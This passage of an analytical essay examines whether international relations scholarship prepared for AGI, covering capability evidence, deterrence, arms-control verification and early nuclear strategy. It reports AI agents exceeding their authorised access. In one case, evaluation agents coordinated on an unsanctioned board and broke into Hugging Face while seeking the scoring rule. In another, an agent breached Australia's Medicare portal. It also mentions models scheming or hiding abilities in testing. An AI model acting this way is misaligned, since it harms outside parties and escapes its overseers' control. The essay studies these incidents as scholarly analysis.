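Sceptics have stronger evidence on work that computers can't check automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two of them led its index of benchmark results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round, in which the best models averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues suggested that benchmarks make models look more capable because designers often calibrate the tests against earlier AI rather than against people, tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and can't always stop companies from training models for the tests.

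METR reported a similar weakness in the same update as the faster doubling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. His figures imply that OpenAI's models had an 80 percent chance of completing a real task of about 12 minutes, while an extrapolation from METR's chart gave 26.7 hours. The extrapolation overstates the gap. METR's own measurements had reached three hours in April, by Todd's account, which is still 15 times as long as 12 minutes.

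Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a likely explanation. The acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies can use the results to train models. Progress may have been slower in other areas, which include many of the judgements that matter in world politics, such as whether a rival is bluffing, because nobody can mark these right or wrong at the time. Forecasts that AI would soon rival the best mathematicians have therefore fared much better than forecasts that it would soon replace experienced analysts, though a claim about AGI usually includes both.

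### Whether AGI has arrived

Bostrom argued in 2014 that machines could match human intelligence and might surpass it soon afterwards. Scholars now disagree about whether machines have already matched it. In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, and called the evidence clear. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business and education, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that it is far better at some tasks than at others.

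Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. Epoch's results count heavily against any claim that a model meets Rendall and colleagues' standard of the most competent humans. If AGI needs only to match the median person, the case that it has arrived is much stronger, because the median person could not meet Epoch's staff standard either.

Some sceptical claims are hard to score for a different reason. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The claim has no date, and "current approaches" keep changing. If a new training method produced AGI next year, the 76 percent could still be right, but a government that had taken their answer to mean AGI was remote would have made a serious mistake.

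There is now some evidence on how AGI might lead to superintelligence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up AI research at one company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

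Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Even with unlimited AI labour, a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. A referee could fairly have called the whole mechanism speculative in 2014, whereas a referee in 2026 has measurements of its early stages but not its later ones.

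### Loss of control

Bostrom also warned in 2014 that a system with badly specified goals could escape its makers' control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation* of the incident, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

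This is good evidence for part of Bostrom's warning, because the agents took unauthorised actions, coordinated, and affected an organisation outside the test. Rendall and colleagues had argued that an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, and curiosity about a scoring rule requires neither. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies and a critic of science-fiction scenarios, accepts that AI systems are now breaking out of their containers. He recalled predicting in 2024 that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from failed alignment than from "sci-fi-style malignant agency", and thought that events were in some sense bearing this out.

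The break-in is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents did not need to exceed human ability in nearly every domain to carry it out, and investigators were able to reconstruct it within weeks. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skills, so their choice of target and the way they organised themselves were more surprising than the fact that they attacked. The incident does not show that such agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down, let alone govern anyone.

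Few AI researchers named this kind of danger as their main concern before it happened. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 of them what one thing worried them most about AI. Three percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control, while about 11 percent named malicious use by people and 5 percent named hype. Only about 4 percent of the researchers invited answered, and the question did not measure how likely they thought any outcome was, so someone who gave human extinction a 5 percent chance might still have written "misinformation". The survey is therefore a guide to researchers' priorities in 2024 but a poor test of whether loss of control was a real possibility.

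In 2015, a referee could fairly have objected that a paper on loss of control had no real cases to study. The same objection would be wrong now for a paper on unauthorised conduct by AI agents, but still fair for a paper that treated the Hugging Face incident as a small-scale case of AI taking over the world.

### Power and war

Payne warned in 2018 that a race to build AGI could lead rivals to take great risks, and Rendall and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2026. By December of that year, no state had gained a decisive advantage from AI, no government had openly gone to war to stop a rival from building AGI, and no nuclear power had lost its deterrent.

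The claims are conditional, so the absence of these events does not refute them. The claim that states may attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence, for example, can be tested only when a state gets that close. The peace so far also does little to support Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, because nobody has tried to use AGI to defeat a deterrent.

Anyone who believes that AGI has already arrived has to explain why none of these effects followed. They can answer that the effects require superintelligence or take time to develop. Either way, they have to accept that AGI in the modest sense did not overturn the balance of power when it appeared, and that a paper predicting immediate upheaval from "AGI" without defining it would have been wrong.

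Conditional claims can be checked before the decisive moment if they imply earlier signs. Payne, for example, expected that states might be unsure whose AI was better. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong. Evidence from 2026 supports these claims. METR's tests, Epoch's tasks and Naam's figures from inside companies give very different impressions of models from the same year, and Anthropic withheld much of what METR found most useful. A foreign intelligence service would have the same difficulties with less access. The signs of a race between governments are more mixed. American officials talk as though one is under way, but Rendall and colleagues concluded that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

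### How sceptical forecasts have done

In 2025 several sceptics, including Horowitz and Kahn, argued that superintelligence was not imminent. They have been right so far, since nobody has built it. But "imminent" has no date, so their forecast can't clearly fail until superintelligence arrives. Lindsay made a more testable forecast by putting the chance of AGI by 2027 at approximately zero. Under his demanding definition, he may well be right that AGI won't arrive by then, but that would be weak support for his estimate, because even if the true chance were 10 percent, AGI would fail to arrive nine times in ten.

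Some confident scepticism has already proved wrong. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to forecast the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Most experts would probably have agreed with Marcus, given their median date of 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent, but that estimate allowed for a possibility that Marcus dismissed. Marcus's phrase was therefore hype, even though he was criticising optimism. Schmidt's success does not mean that a journal should have published his forecast, because a referee would have needed to see his reasons.

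Scepticism about the effects of AI has been more accurate than scepticism about its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Over the following 18 months, models improved faster than most forecasters had expected, but the large economic effects did not appear.

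Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, made the strongest current case that the pace of AI's effects depends more on institutions than on capability. Their case is strong partly because it does not depend on slow progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, call advanced AI transformative, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that society can change only as fast as people and organisations do.

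Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and finding more promising drugs does not shorten the trials. Kapoor and colleagues start from this point and ask whether regulators could make testing faster. Armed forces have similar bottlenecks, as Fearon argued about drone swarms. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge such bottlenecks as an objection to forecasts of very rapid change.

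Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. This result and METR's estimate that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic could both be true, because agents that can't choose a good research question can still greatly speed up the work of people who can. The two would conflict if companies started to do without those people, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

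Kapoor and colleagues' argument is weaker for some of the dangers that concern IR scholars. Slow institutions delay the benefits of a technology because somebody has to adopt it first, but it can harm people who never adopted it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's agents attacked it. A company could also go through much of an intelligence explosion inside its own data centres before any army or ministry had to change how it works. Kapoor and colleagues address part of this problem by calling for resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

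## Blind spot: whether the discipline was unprepared

Most forecasters underestimated AI, so IR scholars, who wrote little about AGI, may have been unprepared for it. But they had a blind spot only if AGI falls within IR, they could have known more about it than they did, they failed to notice or correct this gap, and the gap had bad consequences.

Arms races, deterrence and preventive war are IR topics by any definition, and loss of control is partly one. IR scholars can't predict whether an AI system will resist its makers, but they should have something to say about how governments would react if one did.

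### Neglect, delay and division of labour

Deliberate neglect is one of several things that can look like a blind spot from outside. Horowitz, for example, left AGI out of his 2018 article and explained why. Such a decision becomes a blind spot only if its reasons stop holding and nobody rechecks them.

A gap can also be a publishing delay. The American Political Science Association (2026) set up a task force on AI in the fall of 2025 and released draft chapters the following May, but the finished book (2027) is not due until January. In Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026), co-editor Nathaniel Persily explained that the topic was moving too fast to wait for print. Even the drafts came out two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

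Or other fields may be studying the problem instead. Philosophers and computer scientists wrote about loss of control long before most IR scholars did, and IR scholars could borrow their results. This division of labour fails if nobody borrows them. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton gave the example of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with the data it learns from. Computer scientists had written extensively about the methods, but Burton found "almost nothing" on the political causes and consequences. He wanted IR scholars who study AI to spend as much time reading computer science journals as their own.

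AI companies now do some of IR's work too. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's own analysis of how AI could affect deterrence, national power and states' ability to understand their surroundings. It is based partly on interviews with senior national security leaders. If IR scholars leave such questions to the companies, the answers will come from people with a stake in them.

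### What a prepared discipline would have had ready

A prepared discipline would have had work on at least three problems: attacks meant to stop a rival's AI programme, the verification of AI agreements, and a state's responsibility for what a company's AI agent does abroad.

IR scholars already had most of the material they needed to analyse preventive attack decades ago. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, published with RAND in September 2025, Karl Mueller applied to AI the ideas in Glenn Snyder's 1961 book on deterrence and defence, a 1971 World Politics article on the use of rewards, and a 2006 RAND study of preventive attack. A state that feared losing the AI race might attack a rival's laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supply or researchers. It could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. Many of these methods have already been used to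 try to stop countries from building nuclear weapons.

Mueller described three ways to discourage such an attack. A state can protect its AI industry by hiding, hardening or duplicating facilities, but it pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever remains exposed. It can threaten retaliation, which is cheaper for a country that already has strong armed forces but unconvincing against a small or untraceable attack. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans. These methods can conflict, since a state can't make its data centres safe from attack and also leave them vulnerable to show good intentions. Mueller therefore favoured measures that strengthen one method without weakening another, such as better ways to trace attackers. He added that China might not want to attack at all if it expected to copy American advances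 and put them to better use.

Hardly any of this depends on how AI works, so a competent deterrence scholar could have written most of it in 2015. Payne sketched the danger in *Survival* in 2018, but RAND's detailed studies date from 2025. IR scholars therefore had the necessary ideas for a long time but were slow to combine them.

The journals did better on verification. In 2023, International Organization published Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory of arms control for dual-use technologies, and the Texas National Security Review published an article by Megan Lamberth and Scharre on arms control for AI. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, whether states can verify an agreement depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look closely if the uses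 are hard to tell apart, but a close look at a deeply integrated technology exposes unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone".

Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the 2025 collection put AI there. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which is one reason governments let them in. Inspectors of an advanced AI model would probably need its algorithms and training data, and could learn a great deal about everything the country uses it for. Vaynman and Volpe therefore proposed the more modest aim of keeping military AI recognisable. A group of leading states and companies could require military systems to use distinct hardware or safety procedures, and companies might join to avoid losing government contracts.

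The leading journals had no blind spot here. The theory was published before most governments began discussing AI agreements, and it could be applied to AGI within two years. But it assumed that the major powers would reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs would be fairly public. An intelligence explosion inside one company would violate both assumptions, and Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's October assessment is already evidence against the second.

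### The Medicare breach

The remaining problem is responsibility for AI agents abroad. It became a practical one in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

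International law covers part of this. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for a private company's conduct if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the US government neither ordered nor directed the breach, this rule does not apply. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. That rule would be hard to apply if American officials knew no more than Australian ones.

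IR scholars have studied how governments came to answer for privateers and mercenaries, and how they use hackers they can disown. In 2024, Erskine asked what a machine would need before it could bear duties of its own. The Medicare case combines these subjects in an unfamiliar way, because no person seems to have chosen to attack Australia. It is hard to establish whether any IR scholar had worked through such a case before June 2026, since the relevant writing could be in law, ethics or cybersecurity journals under many names. A proper search would be needed before concluding that this knowledge is missing.

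The problem for IR would be clearer if the agent had instead entered a Chinese ministry's network. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to an American company, but they could not easily tell whether the American government had ordered it, and three months of silence would look like concealment.

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, governments adopted a convention that requires states to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation abroad. A similar agreement for AI would also have to make companies report incidents to their governments, because a government can't report an incident it hasn't heard about.

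### Whether existing theory is enough

A common reply to the charge that IR was unprepared is that it needs no special theory of AGI, because its existing theories already apply. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) is a good test of this. Weisiger, who studies war at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that he could not judge how likely AGI was to arrive soon, so he asked what it would do for the country that built it. He separated two possible advantages, better decisions and faster ones.

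Weisiger's argument about better decisions comes from game theory. In war each side tries to be unpredictable, and unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve. Suppose, for example, that two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. If the second player decides by tossing the coin, the first wins half the time, however clever the first player is. Weisiger concluded that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time.

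He applied this to Germany's conquest of France in 1940. French and British generals could have cut off the German army if they had recognised its plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, though the plan looks brilliant now. AGI might have found the best plan available, but carrying it out would still have been a gamble. If defenders spread out, hid and gave up ground to gain time, even the attack with the lowest losses would still have heavy ones. An early military AGI might also have odd weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Weisiger thought AGI was most likely to outdo humans in cyberattacks, but would have no reliable way into systems that defenders had physically disconnected from other networks.

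Speed could matter more, since drone swarms might overwhelm local defences or constant surveillance might leave an army nowhere to hide. Weisiger answered that opponents adapt. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army that relied on AGI would therefore have to keep replacing equipment, and the output of its factories would limit how much AGI could help. Nuclear weapons would still protect a country's most important interests.

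Even a decisive victory might not give the winner the political result it wanted. The United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq despite ample military power. People who suspected that every friendly message was AGI propaganda might resist an occupier more fiercely. Weisiger therefore expected the first country with a military AGI to gain less than many people assume. If leaders agreed with him, they would have little reason to race in secret or attack a rival's programme.

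Much of this is persuasive, and Weisiger needed only a short essay and familiar ideas about war to say it, which is evidence that existing theory carries over. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* supports his emphasis on organisation with the example of the aircraft carrier, which transformed naval warfare when the Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield.

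Two steps in the argument are weaker. The coin game has fixed rules, whereas a more intelligent opponent in war may find moves that the other side does not know exist. In 1940, radar greatly reduced how much British commanders had to guess about where German bombers were, without making them better at guessing. Disconnecting a system is also an imperfect defence. Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection.

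In a companion essay, *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, relied on history instead of theory. She classed AGI as an information technology because it has physical effects only when someone connects it to hardware. She then compared what states had agreed about nine earlier technologies. They negotiated treaties on aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission, but adopted voluntary measures or nothing for computer networks and automation. She expected voluntary measures or nothing for AGI too.

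Nine cases is a small sample, and two of them fit the pattern poorly. Dumbacher listed autonomy in weapons with the physical technologies, but states have only a political declaration on it. The international radio regulations are a binding treaty, even though she listed the radio spectrum with the information technologies. The pattern may still hold, but it does not prove that AGI is beyond formal control.

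Burton looked at theory more broadly and thought much of it applied to AI. He started with the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis argued in a well-known 1978 article is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The concept suits AI well because, from outside, a data centre that designs medicines looks much like one that plans attacks. Burton also thought theories of international institutions could help explain new rules for AI, and Marxist, feminist and postcolonial work could explain who gains and who loses from it.

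Burton mentions AGI only once in his essay, where he argues that talk of an existential threat serves political and commercial purposes, including the funding of military AI. He may be right, but he treats AGI as a subject of political talk, and his analysis would be the same whether or not anyone could build it. He also considers existing theory insufficient, and warns that IR and security studies will stagnate unless scholars develop their theories further with help from other fields.

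### AI as an actor

Weisiger and Mueller both analysed AGI as something a state would own and use. Mueller mentioned in a footnote that AI might take control of weapons and start a war on its own, but called this unlikely and avoidable in the near term and set it aside. Dumbacher touched on AI acting against human control in part of a sentence, about models that might scheme or hide their abilities during testing. Fearon had no considered view on the subject. It is reasonable to limit the scope of a short paper, but because several authors did so in the same way, readers who get a thorough account of AGI as a weapon learn almost nothing about how it might become an opponent.

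Existing theory is harder to apply to this kind of opponent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had no territory or population for a state to threaten. They wanted information about a scoring rule, and no government could have threatened to withhold it because none could have guessed in advance that they would want it.

Bargaining is difficult for a different reason, because others may not be able to trust an AI system's promises. Many IR scholars explain war as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting, often because one side could not trust the other to keep it. An AI system may run as thousands of copies, and a promise from one copy may not bind the rest. Its makers could also change its goals with an update. IR scholars already know milder versions of this problem from rebel movements that split and governments that lose elections, so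 they would have something to build on.

In 2016, Ayoub and Payne wrote about conflict between humans and a powerful AI, and Rendall and colleagues returned to the subject ten years later. The idea was therefore available to anyone who looked for it, but IR lacked the replies, corrections and tests that normally follow an interesting argument.

### Who has tried to fill the gap

Farrell wrote in *AI as Governance*, an article in the Annual Review of Political Science, that political scientists had said "remarkably little" about AI of any kind, and suggested that its technical complexity may have put them off. *International Politics of AI*, the American Political Science Association's call for a workshop in April 2025, asked whether AI might reorder military power drastically enough to cause arms races or a war between great powers. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS,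 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the effect of AGI on rivalry between the United States and China had received "comparatively less rigorous attention". Its researchers avoided the argument over timing by assuming that AGI was imminent or already existed, and asked what would follow.

The most substantial attempt was the joint project of RAND and Perry World House, which commissioned five papers. Two contributors disagreed directly. Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time would be a long period before AGI in which states were unsure of each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argued that speed itself was the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. The editors did not choose between them, and wrote that the answer would probably depend on how much harm competitive pressure does and whether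 it also makes states less open.

The five papers fill about 50 pages. According to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, the centre also held a conference on AI in October 2025. It published Weisiger's and Dumbacher's essays the next month. This was quick by academic standards, but the editors of the RAND volume only corrected spelling and edited lightly before publishing the papers. Journal referees might have asked Vaynman and Volpe to defend the assumption that rivals would reach AGI together.

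APSA's task force had a much wider subject. Its volume, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, edited by Persily and Tucker (2026), has twelve chapters by nearly 60 scholars on topics from elections and jobs to teaching. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) is the closest to IR. It presents AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a single new weapon, and argues that rivalry increasingly depends on control of chips, computing power and data centres, and on how well institutions adopt AI. It also argues that governments are moving from traditional arms control towards export controls, standards and voluntary commitments because AI capability is hard to measure.

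Neither the chapter's abstract nor its 15 keywords mention AGI or superintelligence. The full chapter may well discuss AGI, but the abstract and keywords do not present it as a main theme. The report's *Introduction* (2026) ends with an epilogue on agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. That subject is closer to the Medicare breach than most writing on AGI is, and the task force could address part of the problem of AI as an actor without using the term AGI.

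By the end of 2025, IR scholars had noticed AGI as a source of power and danger between states. It is easier to argue that they overlooked it during the preceding decade, and that they overlooked AI that acts on its own.

### What officials and scholars have been asked

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including former senior defence officials and retired generals. According to the summary of its report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032, and the median respondent was 90 percent confident that it would arrive by 2040. The full report (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds that respondents expected superintelligence roughly five years after AGI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within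 ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.

The respondents were not typical officials, since about 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. The organisers also overstated one result. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes a co-author as saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the median response was only 33 percent. However, the survey closed on July 15, shortly before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the respondents' concern about control was not a reaction to that news.

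The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, regularly runs short polls on current events, inviting every IR scholar it can find at American universities. Two recent polls make a useful comparison with the practitioners' survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | 111 national security practitioners | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | More than 70, including when AGI will arrive |
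| TRIP Snap Poll 22 | 726 IR scholars, 13.6 percent of those invited | April 29 to May 8, 2025 | None |
| TRIP Snap Poll 24 | 949 IR scholars, 15.6 percent of those invited | March 3 to 5, 2026 | None |

The 2026 poll, reported in *TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues 2026), was about the war with Iran, so the lack of a question on AI is unsurprising. The omission is more telling in the 2025 poll, which covered Greenland, tariffs, foreign aid and the World Health Organization (Peterson, Powers and Tierney 2025, *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*). Respondents to that poll also estimated the chance of a war between the United States and China over the next decade, at about 29 percent on average, and TRIP could have asked about AGI in the same form. In the practitioners' survey, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the same two countries.

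TRIP's other recent polls also had different subjects. *Snap Poll 18* (Powers and Tierney, 2023) covered unrest in Russia and immigration, *Snap Poll 19* (Tierney, 2024) campus protests, trade and Ukraine, *Snap Poll 21* (Tierney, 2024) the American election, and *Snap Poll 23* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) Iran and Israel. The most recent full survey on TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* page dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. One of these may have included an isolated question on AI, but TRIP does not appear to have devoted any poll to AGI.

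TRIP also asks scholars to choose their main area of research from 20 named fields. These include religion, global health and the history of the discipline, which only four respondents chose in 2026. None of the 20 is technology. A scholar who works on AI has to choose something like international security, or "other", so nobody can use these polls to count such scholars.

IR scholars might also expect AGI by 2032, but the people who track opinion in the discipline have not asked them and so have no figure. Organisations closer to government have collected their own figures, as has the Council on Foreign Relations. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, respondents worried that AI companies would gain power over the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

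### Whether the gap did any harm

Suppose International Security had published a good article in 2016 on preventive attack against AI programmes. If Lynn-Jones is right that articles affect policy mainly through students, a master's student who read it in 2017 could have spent nine years in government by 2026, long enough to be writing the memos that ministers read. An article published in 2024 would have reached almost nobody in this way. Any harm through teaching therefore comes mostly from what journals did not publish in the mid-2010s, when the evidence for AGI was weakest and referees had the best reasons to hesitate.

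A more direct effect on policy is doubtful. IR scholars wrote a great deal about autonomous weapons, yet in June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomy and to adopt the most advanced AI models faster. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also quote the claim in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A large body of published research, including studies of arms races and military accidents, bears on that judgement. That research did not prevent it, so a few articles on AGI probably would not have either.

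Officials also had other sources on AGI, including RAND's reports and the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their foreword to the practitioners' survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, wrote that the national security community had largely judged AI correctly but that institutions had not acted on that judgment. If so, officials did not need scholars to tell them that AGI mattered. TRIP also surveys policymakers, as it did for its *Policymaker Report 2022*, and could settle some of this by asking them which academic work on AI they have used.

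The harm is more plausible where officials knew about a problem but had no workable plan for it. The practitioners told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a warning sign that AI was escaping control. IR scholars know how to design arrangements that suspicious governments will accept. Such work can seem useless for years and then become urgent within a week. Governments could agree on the nuclear accident convention five months after Chernobyl partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had drawn up guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. Those experts worked for an agency and did not need a journal, but the work still had to be done before the accident.

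## Standards of evidence for a technology without precedent

Referees usually judge an article on world politics by how well it explains past events. Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so editors need another way to tell sound work from hype. Scholars of nuclear strategy have had a similar problem since 1945, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

### What disciplined early nuclear strategy

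Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Within days he gave up studying sea power to write about the bomb, according to *Brodie and the Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. By February 1946 he and four colleagues had a draft for private circulation, *Atomic Power and World Order* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which became the book *The Absolute Weapon* later that year.

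In his chapter *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie reasoned from the assumptions that atomic bombs could destroy a country's cities in a day, that no specific defence was in sight, that the great powers were already within range of each other, and that even a large lead in bombs and aircraft gave no real security. He wrote only that none of these assumptions was obviously untrue, so no military programme was adequate unless it considered that they might be true.

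Brodie also looked for assumptions others had left out. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb's design, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie pointed out that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. A state would gain little by striking first if it expected to lose its own cities hours or days later, and a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. He concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, now had to prevent them. He then examined how deterrence might fail, for example if one state secretly broke an international ban and became the only one with the bomb.

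Twelve years later, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter attacked the common belief that deterrence was automatic. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) listed six hurdles for any force meant to strike back. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

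Much of the essay is arithmetic. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten old American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even a Soviet Union with 10,000 nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of the ten would survive, even in very strong shelters, at about one in a million. Readers can check this. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each shelter, each missile needs only a 1 or 2 percent chance of destroying its target. Wohlstetter also used figures from congressional hearings to show that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, though many people believed that a third of American bombers were in the air and ready for combat at any time.

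He was just as suspicious of forecasts about technology. His colleagues had compared early claims about missiles and aircraft with the results and found large errors, almost all on the optimistic side. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to $2 million in 1957.

Thomas Schelling relied on simple models. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The example contains no facts about nuclear weapons, but anyone can follow it and ask whether it fits two states with vulnerable missiles.

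Journals played only a small part in this. Schelling published an essay on bargaining in the American Economic Review in 1956 and one on limited war in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 1957. But Brodie's contribution was a book chapter, and *The Delicate Balance of Terror* was a RAND paper before it appeared in Foreign Affairs. Colleagues did much of what referees do. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked more than 30 people at RAND, including Brodie and Schelling, for criticism and advice.

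The strategists still made mistakes. Brodie thought it would matter relatively little if one side had more bombs, a view close to the one Wohlstetter later attacked. Wohlstetter expected a vast increase in the force the Soviet Union could use in an attack at short notice, and warned that the United States might be unable to deter it at critical times in the 1960s. But in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Deterrence held throughout the decade, though perhaps partly because the United States took some of the precautions Wohlstetter wanted.

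Schelling's ideas about coercion fared badly in Vietnam. From 1965 the United States bombed the North with gradually increasing force, much as his theory of bargaining suggested, but failed to make its leaders give up the war. They evidently cared more about winning than about what the bombers could destroy. The Americans could not have learned this from a model, because the other side's values are an input to the model.

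Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) says that Brodie got some predictions wrong but that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future. That is an admirer's verdict, and people are more likely to reread the early strategists whose predictions turned out well. It is still fair to say that the strategists' explicit assumptions, arithmetic and tough colleagues allowed others to find their errors.

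Unlike AGI, the bomb existed when Brodie wrote about it. He knew what it had done to Hiroshima, and engineers can measure a missile's range and explosive yield. He was uncertain mainly about how governments would behave. A scholar of superintelligence is also uncertain about what the machine could do, and has to assume its abilities. This difference was smaller for Wohlstetter, who discussed several weapons that engineers had yet to build. It has also shrunk for scholars of AGI, who by 2026 have working AI agents to study.

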